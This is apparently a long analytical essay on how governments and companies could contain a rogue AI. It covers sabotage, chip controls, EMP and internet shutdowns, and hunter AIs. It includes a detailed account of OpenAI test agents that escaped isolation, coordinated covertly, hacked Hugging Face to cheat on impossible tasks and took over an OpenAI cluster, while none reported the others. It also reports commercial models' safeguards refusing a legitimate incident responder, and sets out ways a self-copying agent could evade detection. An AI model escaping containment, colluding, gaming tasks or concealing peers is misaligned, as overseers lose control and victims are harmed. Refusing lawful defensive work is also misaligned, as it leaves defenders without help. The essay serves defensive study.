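They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe that it already exists. The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spying on the developers' messages and phones.
2. Secret sabotage, such as bribing staff or corrupting a training run.
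3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or its power station.
4. Physical attacks on the data centre.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The idea is attractive to a defender with weaker AI because none of these steps requires the better model. A large training project depends on thousands of chips, a cooling system and trustworthy staff all working for months, and an attacker has to disrupt only one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the rival could protect itself by building underground, which they estimate would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

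Detection is a serious problem for this plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this kind of standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Satellites can find a very large data centre but cannot show what it is running. A rival might also make its decisive advance through better algorithms, without new buildings that satellites could detect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine the code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. They call this speculative, though increasingly plausible.

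Secrecy also weakens the threat of sabotage. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so an attacker can disguise sabotage as an ordinary fault. This may delay the project, but a government that blames a software bug won't take the delay as a warning.

Attacks on foreign AI projects could also escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that these projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want states to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means and to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures could reduce the harm, but an American strike on Chinese soil, or the reverse, could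 still start a nuclear war.

Past sabotage has mostly delayed its targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Iran replaced the equipment it lost, and North Korea has nuclear weapons. A year's delay may be worth more in AI than in those cases if the defender uses it well, because the technology moves so fast.

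The strategy works least well against dispersed sites. Training may need one huge cluster, but afterwards the rival can copy the weights to dozens of places and run the model on a few racks in each. Sabotage then comes too late, much as the strikes on Amazon's data centres did not stop customers who had backups elsewhere. A state that only shelters a downloaded model has no large project to sabotage. Threats also cannot deter a rogue AI that does not care about them, though they might deter its host government.

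Deterrence by sabotage is therefore most convincing as a way to keep another state from starting a very large, visible training run. It is much less useful against a finished model, which the defender will face in most of the cases discussed so far.

### Denying chips to havens

Another approach is to deter countries from becoming havens. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An international agency would certify each country's rules for the most advanced AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a chip registry and later add random audits and security features on the chips.

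The chip industry suits such an agreement better than the nuclear industry does. Belfield points out that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. Countries would also benefit from joining because they would get access to chips they cannot make.

This could work well with weak host countries. A poor country that wants a data centre has little reason to protect somebody else's AI system, and might accept inspectors and police training in return for chips. But the certificate would have to depend on what the country's authorities do, because a government can pass a good law and never enforce it.

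The proposal is less promising against rivals. China makes some of its own chips and gets others through smugglers, and any country the agreement cut off could keep using the chips it already had.

In the earlier worked example, the 50 chips in a haven grew to 3,200 in 180 days, more than the defender had removed elsewhere. An agreement that keeps a haven small from the beginning is therefore far more useful than one meant to shrink it later.

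Belfield designed the scheme for training runs that cost billions of dollars, and concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if developers needed far less compute or learned to train large models across many scattered sites. The scheme already cannot control small-scale inference. An opponent could keep its weights and cryptocurrency keys on one ordinary server in a haven and do all its heavy computing on rented or hijacked chips in other countries. No chip agreement would stop that server, though the defender could still target the chips it used.

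### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that some AI systems could do without a haven in any particular place. These are agents that armed forces would build to plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. A state might want such an agent to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water. The agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that strikes back after an attack has destroyed the government, which may appeal to small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

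The danger they describe is that the state loses control of the agent. A robot tank would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, but a cyber agent could copy itself to machines all over the world, or split its model into pieces and store each in several places. If investigators seized one machine, the others would replace it. The defender would have to find every piece, and might never know whether it had succeeded.

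Some of this is closer to reality than when the paper appeared. Dubber and Lazar considered independent decision-making the weakest part of such a system. Air and colleagues' agents have since copied themselves without human help, though only to easy targets. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the hackers who misused Claude in 2025 automated 80 to 90% of the operation.

Splitting a model into pieces is more doubtful, because the pieces would have to exchange data constantly over slow and unreliable connections. Dubber and Lazar accept that this would make the agent slow and easier to notice, but they consider it an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. Until someone does, each working copy needs suitable chips in one place, and the owner of those chips can switch them off.

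Another objection is that defenders would notice the large files moving between machines. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time. They add that an agent could install its full model only on idle machines with good chips and leave tiny programs elsewhere. This answer is reasonable for badly monitored networks but weaker for the large cloud companies, which keep usage and billing records.

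According to both sources, a ban is unlikely to work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and the flaws a government exploits become useless once it shows them to inspectors. Just Security recommends narrower promises, above all never to use such agents against the systems that control nuclear weapons. An agent that entered one of those systems by mistake could cause a nuclear crisis before anyone had time to explain.

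The problem is global if copies of an agent can run on poorly defended machines anywhere, because the defender then has to find copies in friendly countries and at home as well as close the havens. An agent that attacks everyone's power stations also threatens its maker, so even a rival that built it may want help removing it. A rival that still controls its agent has no such reason to cooperate, and the defender may not be able to tell whether the rival has lost control.

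## Shutting down infrastructure that everyone shares

A rogue AI might copy itself to so many machines in so many countries that governments could not find enough of them by checking accounts and buildings one at a time. Governments might then consider shutting down something everyone uses, such as the internet, hoping to hurt the AI more than themselves.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three extreme responses: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI that fights the rogue one. Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked with Smith and colleagues on the robot insurgency exercise, complained in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how effective they would be.

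The paper assumes an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government, and can run without human maintainers. It covers only options that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres, isolating infected networks, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer also excludes missile strikes and microwave weapons because they would be difficult to scale worldwide. His pessimistic conclusions therefore apply to a government that acts alone and without preparation. He thinks that governments that had planned together could use many local and national measures instead.

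### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude or in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a huge area. The Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) describes three components of the pulse. E1 is the fastest and most dangerous to electronics, E2 resembles lightning, and E3 is a slower pulse that can damage the power grid.

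E1 creates a voltage in any piece of metal that acts as an antenna. For a short conductor of length L in a field of strength E, the voltage is roughly

V = E × L.

The field can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, according to a figure Vermeer takes from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010). One centimetre of metal would then pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. Devices on long cables are more vulnerable. A bigger bomb would barely strengthen the field, which levels off near this peak.

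Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces the field tenfold, so the same centimetre of metal would pick up only 50 volts. Masonry and concrete offer less protection, though still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that large data centres are especially well shielded, but according to a presentation published by the telecoms standards body ATIS (2026), their densely packed equipment may be more vulnerable.

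Experts also disagree about the power grid. In tests, the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, exposed the relays that protect power lines to a simulated E1 pulse. *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) objected that the institute had not properly assessed how relays would respond from the start of E1 to the end of E3, or whether widespread relay failures could bring down the whole grid. Vermeer doubts that anyone can know the full effects without setting off a real pulse.

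The pulse is also near its peak strength over only a small part of the area it affects. A weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up for its pulse to reach peak strength on the ground. The pulse could then affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of the peak over only about 100,000, an area the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out, because each disturbs the atmosphere that the next depends on to produce its pulse.

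Vermeer concludes that the plan could work only if four things were true:

1. The pulse would damage enough of the electronics the AI uses.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and could deliver them.
3. The damage would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and keep fighting it.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The fourth is a problem even if the pulse works perfectly, because it would look to other governments like a nuclear first strike. A few detonations might be enough if the government knew which data centres to target, but then it could cut their power instead.

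### Turning off the global internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. Vermeer examines three ways to shut the internet down: through its routing, its domain names and its physical connections.

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. A small number of very large networks, called Tier 1 providers, carry traffic between the others. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most Tier 1 providers are probably based outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse such a sudden change. A capable AI might also route traffic through smaller networks it controlled.

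The domain name system translates a web address into the numerical address of a server. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The American government could therefore reach this system more easily than the routing system. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other servers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. People would then struggle to find almost anything online, but an AI could keep a list of the numerical addresses it needed.

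The internet has too many physical connections to cut them all. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and undersea cables, of which over 600 are active or planned, carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents. But traffic is concentrated. Vermeer cites an estimate that data centres in one Virginia county handled 50 to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still work.

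Even a slow connection could be enough to copy a small model. The Qwen model that Air and colleagues used has 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each. At 10 megabits per second, transferring a copy would take three hours. Messages between existing copies would need far less capacity.

None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI. Investigators would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise this work without the internet.

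### Iran's 2026 shutdown

Governments have much more success when they shut down the internet in one country. The campaign group Access Now counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest number on record, according to Vodafone. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) describes them as a routine response to political tension.

Iran carried out the longest nationwide internet shutdown on record. It began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, and the authorities started to restore access 87 days later, on 26 May. Traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic.

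The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company runs Iran's main international gateway. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the company's routers silently discarded traffic while still announcing most of the country's addresses. The number of Iranian computers visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 in early January to between 10,000 and 11,000. Some of those still visible were connected through foreign networks that bypassed the gateway. A separate domestic network kept government and other essential services running.

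Even so, the shutdown was expensive. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that it affected roughly 90 million people. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses probably twice as large. At that rate, 87 days would have cost $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion directly and perhaps $8 billion to $10 billion in total. Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026) puts the cost of the first 82 days lower, at more than $1 billion.

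People with money or official connections could still get online. Senior officials had special SIM cards that worked on the global internet, and the government later gave them to people in some professions. According to *The price of access*, Starlink satellite terminals, which bypass the gateway, reportedly sold for up to $2,000 on the black market, compared with about $550 in neighbouring countries. A rogue AI could also get online through a stolen login or a hijacked terminal.

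Iran has shown that a state can keep most of its population offline for months if it controls the gateway. This would be harder in the United States, which has many more connections to the rest of the world and no single gateway. Vermeer thinks the government might isolate the country by forcing its Tier 1 providers to withdraw their routes. That could slow the arrival of AI copies from abroad, but copies already in the country could keep spreading over domestic connections.

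### AI that hunts other AI

Vermeer's third option is more selective. It has two versions, and nobody has built either. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

Both would need to break into computers and keep running there. This is probably the least speculative part, since any AI able to spread worldwide would already have shown it was possible. Nobody knows whether they could beat an opponent that was adapting to them. Digital vermin would have to modify themselves to survive, which makes it hard to predict what they would do after the crisis. A built-in kill switch would help with the clean-up, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

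A hunter/killer AI would have to be strong enough to defeat the rogue AI and still obey people. Vermeer warns that these requirements may be incompatible, because the restrictions that keep the hunter under control could also stop it from winning. If its owners removed them, they might have a second rogue AI. This worry is realistic, given that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were on the internet unchecked for four days, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

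Even simple software of this kind has caused trouble. In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed the missing security update. Its scans for more computers generated so much traffic that they overloaded many networks.

The hunter's one major advantage over the rogue AI would be computing power. Its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal or rent its own. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided that more computing power does make it more capable. He considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

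The closest existing effort is much less ambitious. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed how it responds to dangerous behaviour by its own agents and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such a system can stop agents on OpenAI's own servers without breaking into anything. Cloud companies could similarly install a hunter on their own machines and give it the access it needs. It would not have to spread by itself, so its owners could switch it off more easily, but it could not reach copies on anyone else's hardware.

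The three options could also interfere with each other. Vermeer suggests that a government might send out specialised AI first, then shut down the internet to stop the rogue AI from spreading again, and keep the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. If the shutdown came first, it would also stop a self-spreading specialised AI from reaching its targets.

### Who depends more on shared infrastructure

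Shutting down shared infrastructure loses its value as a defense if the defender needs the infrastructure more than the opponent does. People need electricity and communications all the time, and hospital patients would die during a month without power. An AI system switched off for that month may lose only time, because it can start again from weights stored on a disk.

| What fails | What the defender loses | What a widely spread AI loses |
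|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Most websites and email after about a day | Little, if it has stored the numerical addresses |
| Internet routing | Online payments, many public services and a way to coordinate the clean-up | Contact between copies, which keep running separately |
| A region's electricity | Hospitals, water supplies, banks and police systems | Running copies in that region, but not the stored weights |
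| Electronics over a wide area | All of these, possibly for a long time | Copies on damaged machines, but not backups elsewhere |

In September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) points out that a power cut would stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the government's own work, while Starlink terminals with batteries or generators might stay online. The report interprets the statement mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals.

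In the earlier model of growth and removal, whether a shutdown is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the opponent's growth rate g and the removal rate h, which may also fall because police and companies lose their connections too. As an example with invented rates, suppose the opponent grows by 2.3% a day, the defender removes 1.5% a day, and a shutdown cuts the growth to 0.3%. If the defender has a separate network and can still remove 1.5% a day, the opponent shrinks by 1.2% a day, but about 35% of it would be left after 87 days, the length of Iran's shutdown. If removal falls to 0.2%, the opponent keeps growing slowly and will speed up again as soon as the internet returns.

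A defending government could shift the balance in its favour by keeping essential services on a network that the opponent cannot easily enter, as Iran did for political reasons. It could also block everything except approved connections. Iran did this after an earlier shutdown in January, when traffic returned to only 25% of its former level, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). A defender's approved list might include hospitals, banks and the teams removing the AI. But if the AI had already broken into one of those organisations, it would have access too.

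A shutdown is also more useful against an opponent whose copies depend on each other than against one whose copies work independently. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of cooperating agents dies out if it falls below about 463 members. Cutting the connections could split a group of 1,000 into three isolated groups of about 333, each too small to survive if its losses continued at the same rate.

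Hospitals and banks can cope with a few hours offline much better than with three months. If the AI is still in one region, a short local shutdown could give investigators time to find the first copies before they spread. After that, each extra day offline harms people about as much as the day before, or more, while the AI's existing copies keep running.

Defenders can reduce their dependence on shared infrastructure before a crisis. Hospitals can practise working offline, and emergency services can keep radios that do not need the internet. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to put resilience and avoiding disaster ahead of winning the AI race. It would be hard to make up for poor preparation after a large attack. According to the ATIS presentation, there are probably too few technicians,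 including outside contractors, to restore phone and internet service after a nationwide electromagnetic pulse.

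## Rules that bind the defender and not its opponent

The main objection to relying on state control is that the law gives the defender its powers but also limits how it can use them, however well prepared it is. For example, police with a warrant for one data centre may not enter the one next door, while an intruder can break into both.

### The law as a handicap

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether obedient AI could protect people from hostile AI, argues that an obedient AI has to stay within the law because courts can hold its operators liable. A hostile AI can copy itself to any server it hacks, hire people with stolen money and manipulate others into helping.

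According to the essay, a government probably could not let its AI ignore the rules. The public would probably object, and more strongly if the AI were more powerful. Legislators could write looser rules for defensive AI, but those rules might themselves endanger people, and few voters would support them without understanding the threat.

In return, the defender gets things that are hard for a lawbreaker to get. The essay lists money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and help from the authorities. These advantages also tend to last longer. An intruder uses a hijacked server for free but loses it when the owner notices, while a state that rents 10,000 chips under contract will still have them next month. A hosting company will also take a warning from the police more seriously than one from a stranger, though an AI that can imitate an official's voice may gain some of that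 credibility.

Breaking the law also puts the opponent at risk, because each crime gives the police grounds for a warrant and the victim a reason to call them. An opponent that avoids crime has to earn money and rent chips like any other business, and loses most of its advantage over the defender. Persuasion is the main exception, since an AI can manipulate people without committing a crime.

The defender has permission to act against a dangerous AI if its owner wants it stopped. But some owners may think that an AI would govern better than people, and others may not believe that theirs is dangerous. The essay suggests that only the police could then intervene, and only after the AI had broken the law. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly close this gap by letting officials order a large developer to shut down its model even if no crime had taken place.

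### Byrnes's objections

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that good AGIs would often fail to protect people from bad ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Byrnes gives four reasons: attack can be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, the good AGIs may lack resources, and it may be necessary to prevent bad AGIs from existing.

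Attackers often have the advantage because a defender must protect many weak points and an attacker needs only one. This is a strong argument about getting into a system, but an intruder that wants to stay there has to avoid every alarm, and the defender may need only one to work. That advantage does not help the defender against an attack that does its damage at once, such as the release of a pathogen.

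An owner who does not fully trust an AI will not let it spend money or shut down servers by itself. State control reduces the need for trust, because a technician can turn off a server on the AI's advice without giving the AI access to the switch. But human approval is slow. If the AI flags 200 servers an hour and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the defender needs 17 people on duty at all times.

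The objection about resources is the easiest to answer because a state can tax, borrow and hire openly. But it has to spend the money before a crisis, when the danger may look remote.

Byrnes's point about prevention favours measures that work before an opponent exists, such as control over chips and very large training sites. These measures cannot stop somebody from removing the safeguards of a model that is already public, so any defender that has to deal with such models will also need ways to respond once an opponent exists.

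Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, building a huge defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe, or relying on a friendly AGI that people cannot correct or switch off. He thinks governments and companies are unlikely to do any of these, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use an AGI aggressively.

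The friendly AGI would solve the problem of restrictions by removing them, but the defender would then have to hope that its own unrestricted AI had good goals. Vermeer sees the same danger in a hunter/killer AI. But restraint has risks too. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the number of AGIs capable of improving themselves will keep growing if nobody uses an obedient AGI to stop the others.

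### Reckless opponents and fragile people

Christiano lists reckless opponents among the ways his strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Suppose an AI can make a bid for power that has a 5% chance of success and will otherwise lead to its discovery. A government that already controls most of the world's resources would be foolish to take such a risk. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has much less to lose. The philosopher Toby Ord, cited in the multipolar essay, argues that such an AI might rebel while its chances were still poor, because waiting until it was sure of winning would be too risky.

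Many small risks add up. If 14 AIs each make an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%.

However, the defender also learns from each failure. If it learned enough each time to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total risk would stay below 10% no matter how many AIs tried. Reckless AIs are also likely to attack early, before they are at their strongest. A defender with good control over infrastructure should therefore prefer an impatient opponent to a patient one, as long as it can survive the first attempts. According to the essay, early attacks are plausible because an AI may be desperate, overconfident or pursuing some smaller goal, though some people argue that a hostile AI would avoid attacks that are unlikely to succeed and so give no such warning.

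Christiano also lists the fragility of human bodies. People need air, food and medicine, but model weights on a disk do not. A pathogen could kill the engineers who run a data centre without damaging the machines, and the defender has no weapon that would harm only the AI.

For now, an AI that killed those engineers would soon lose its electricity too. That gives a careful AI a strong reason not to kill them, but it may not deter a reckless one. Physical controls can protect the defender more reliably. For example, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which the essay lists as a measure that needs no AI.

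### Winning in a single domain

According to the essay's "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one domain sufficient for a takeover. The domains include hacking, manipulating people and inventing new technology. On this view, control over banks and chips does not help against an AI that wins with a biological weapon.

The theorem is true almost by definition, because a win that is "sufficient for takeover" has already defeated everything else the defender can do. Whether any real domain is like this depends on three conditions:

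1. The opponent needs nothing from outside the domain that the defender could withhold.
2. It can finish before the defender interrupts it.
3. The defender cannot reverse the result with its strengths elsewhere.

The essay gives the example of an AI that escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. This takes hacking, persuasion and access to a weapon, so the AI has to succeed in more than one domain. The defender also has several chances to intervene. If the defender had a 50% chance of stopping each of the four steps, independently of the others, the plan would succeed about 6% of the time.

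In the "Swiss cheese" model, several imperfect layers of defence cover each other's holes. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.1%, provided they fail independently. In practice they may share a weakness, such as a common password system or the same tired staff, and a capable AI will look for it.

The defender's position is worse if winning any one of several domains is enough for its opponent, because the defender then has to hold all of them. With an independent 95% chance of holding each of five domains, it has a 77% chance of holding all five.

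Hacking probably fails the third condition as long as people can turn machines off and rebuild them. Biology is a more plausible candidate. The essay rates it as strongly favouring attackers and says an extremely deadly weapon might be enough, though it calls its ratings speculative. An AI would still need materials, a laboratory and somebody to do the work, so the first condition fails if the defender can block any one of these.

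### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find a way to cheat. The table combines dates from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's accompanying technical report.

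| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of the test, but staff let it continue |
| 8 July | Agents get past their isolation and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
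| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion and takes its first containment measures |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis and warn that it made mistakes, some of which they may have missed.

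The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected them with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts. The attack happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

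The attack on Hugging Face weakened before the company stopped it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. The next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were also using a Modal customer's account. Hugging Face closed the security holes, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

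None of this turned the agents off, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. Between 13 and 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face could protect its own property, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

### Which levers ended the intrusion

Ordinary control over property ended the intrusion. Hugging Face controlled its servers, Modal could shut the agents out of its customer's account, and OpenAI controlled the chips and the model weights. No warrant, seizure, power cut, frozen payment or government shutdown order is known to have played a part. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its models were responsible. But the companies made the connection themselves. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging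 Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two that it had already replaced.

That was a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out. If the companies had been sharing technical warnings, as Kraprayoon and colleagues propose, they might have found the match sooner.

State authorities used their powers later, to investigate. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. It is unclear whether anyone committed a crime. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Police who needed evidence of a crime before acting might have had to settle that question first, while the companies could lock the agents out without answering it.

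OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June. It owned the machines, had an alert and needed nobody's permission, but the staff on duty decided they did not have to stop it. An internal team had also seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the people in charge of the response in July did not understand how serious this was. The defender's problem in this case was recognising the danger, which more legal power would not have solved.

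OpenAI has since changed its rules. Software now reads the models' written reasoning during such tests and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but this is a judgement in hindsight because the company improved the monitoring after studying the incident.

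Even with full control, OpenAI took time to find everything it wanted to turn off. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and had locked away the weights. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which it had missed because hardly anyone was using it. A defender searching other people's data centres would have a much harder job.

### An opponent that was not trying to survive

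The incident gives some support to both sides. The agents ignored the law and got deep into a well-run company's systems within days, as predicted in the objection. Hugging Face then benefited from the kind of lawful help described in the reply: staff working around the clock, outside specialists, a cooperative cloud company and eventually the developer. The agents won in one domain, hacking, but lost their access when Hugging Face replaced the credentials. However, they were not attempting a takeover, so the case doesn't show how such an attempt would have gone.

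The models were not trying to survive either. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Some agreed to wreck their own runs to get information for the others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent was asked to accept "permadeath". An AI that wanted to keep running would have had a reason to copy its weights to a server outside OpenAI's control.

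Some agents showed restraint. One held back from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using its stolen access. Others refused to join the attack. However, none of the roughly 1,200 agents warned OpenAI, and only a handful considered it, so the defender could not rely on the better-behaved agents to report the rest.

OpenAI made the case much easier than most by announcing that it was responsible, sharing evidence and stopping its use of the model. A criminal gang would have moved to new servers after Hugging Face locked it out, and a rival state could have denied everything. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had its own security team and chips, and long experience with AI models. A hospital might not have noticed the intrusion for weeks.

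### Refusals that hindered the responders

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents, including real attack commands. When it tried to use leading commercial AI models to find out what the agents had done, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The Stack reported that these were American models, but Hugging Face did not name them.

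Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

This episode is the clearest real example of restrictions that hurt a defender more than its opponent. OpenAI had reduced the attackers' safeguards, while the victim, Hugging Face, had to use models with their safeguards on. The models' refusals delayed the investigation but did not decide the outcome, because Hugging Face could switch to another model. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and it advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run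 themselves before they need it.

The developers had chosen to make their models refuse, without any law requiring it, and could relax those limits for customers whose identity they had checked. By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams more use of its models' hacking abilities, and had invited other defenders to apply. Such programmes let a developer keep its general safeguards while giving more access to lawful defenders, who can prove their identity more easily than intruders can. An opponent could still steal an approved customer's account, so the developer would have to watch how each customer used the extra access.

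Approval after an attack comes too late for much of the work. A company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night needs to have been approved already, or to have its own model ready. Many small companies have neither the chips nor the staff to run their own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

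Relying on open-weight models also has a drawback, because attackers can download them too. A trusted access programme can give defenders a more capable model than the ones everybody can get, but only if developers approve the hospitals, water companies and small hosting firms likely to need it, not just large technology companies.

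## Attacks on the points of control themselves

The defender can use its points of control only while it still holds them. An order to stop an AI system works only if the data centre's software carries it out, and a threat to cut the power is credible only if the electricity company still controls its own switches. Private companies run most of these systems through software, which they increasingly let AI agents operate. An opponent that gained access to the software could disable the points of control or use them against the defender.

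### Control planes

In a data centre with thousands of machines, software called the control plane decides which programs run where, and starts, stops and moves them. Someone who takes over the control plane can control what the machines run without breaking into them one by one.

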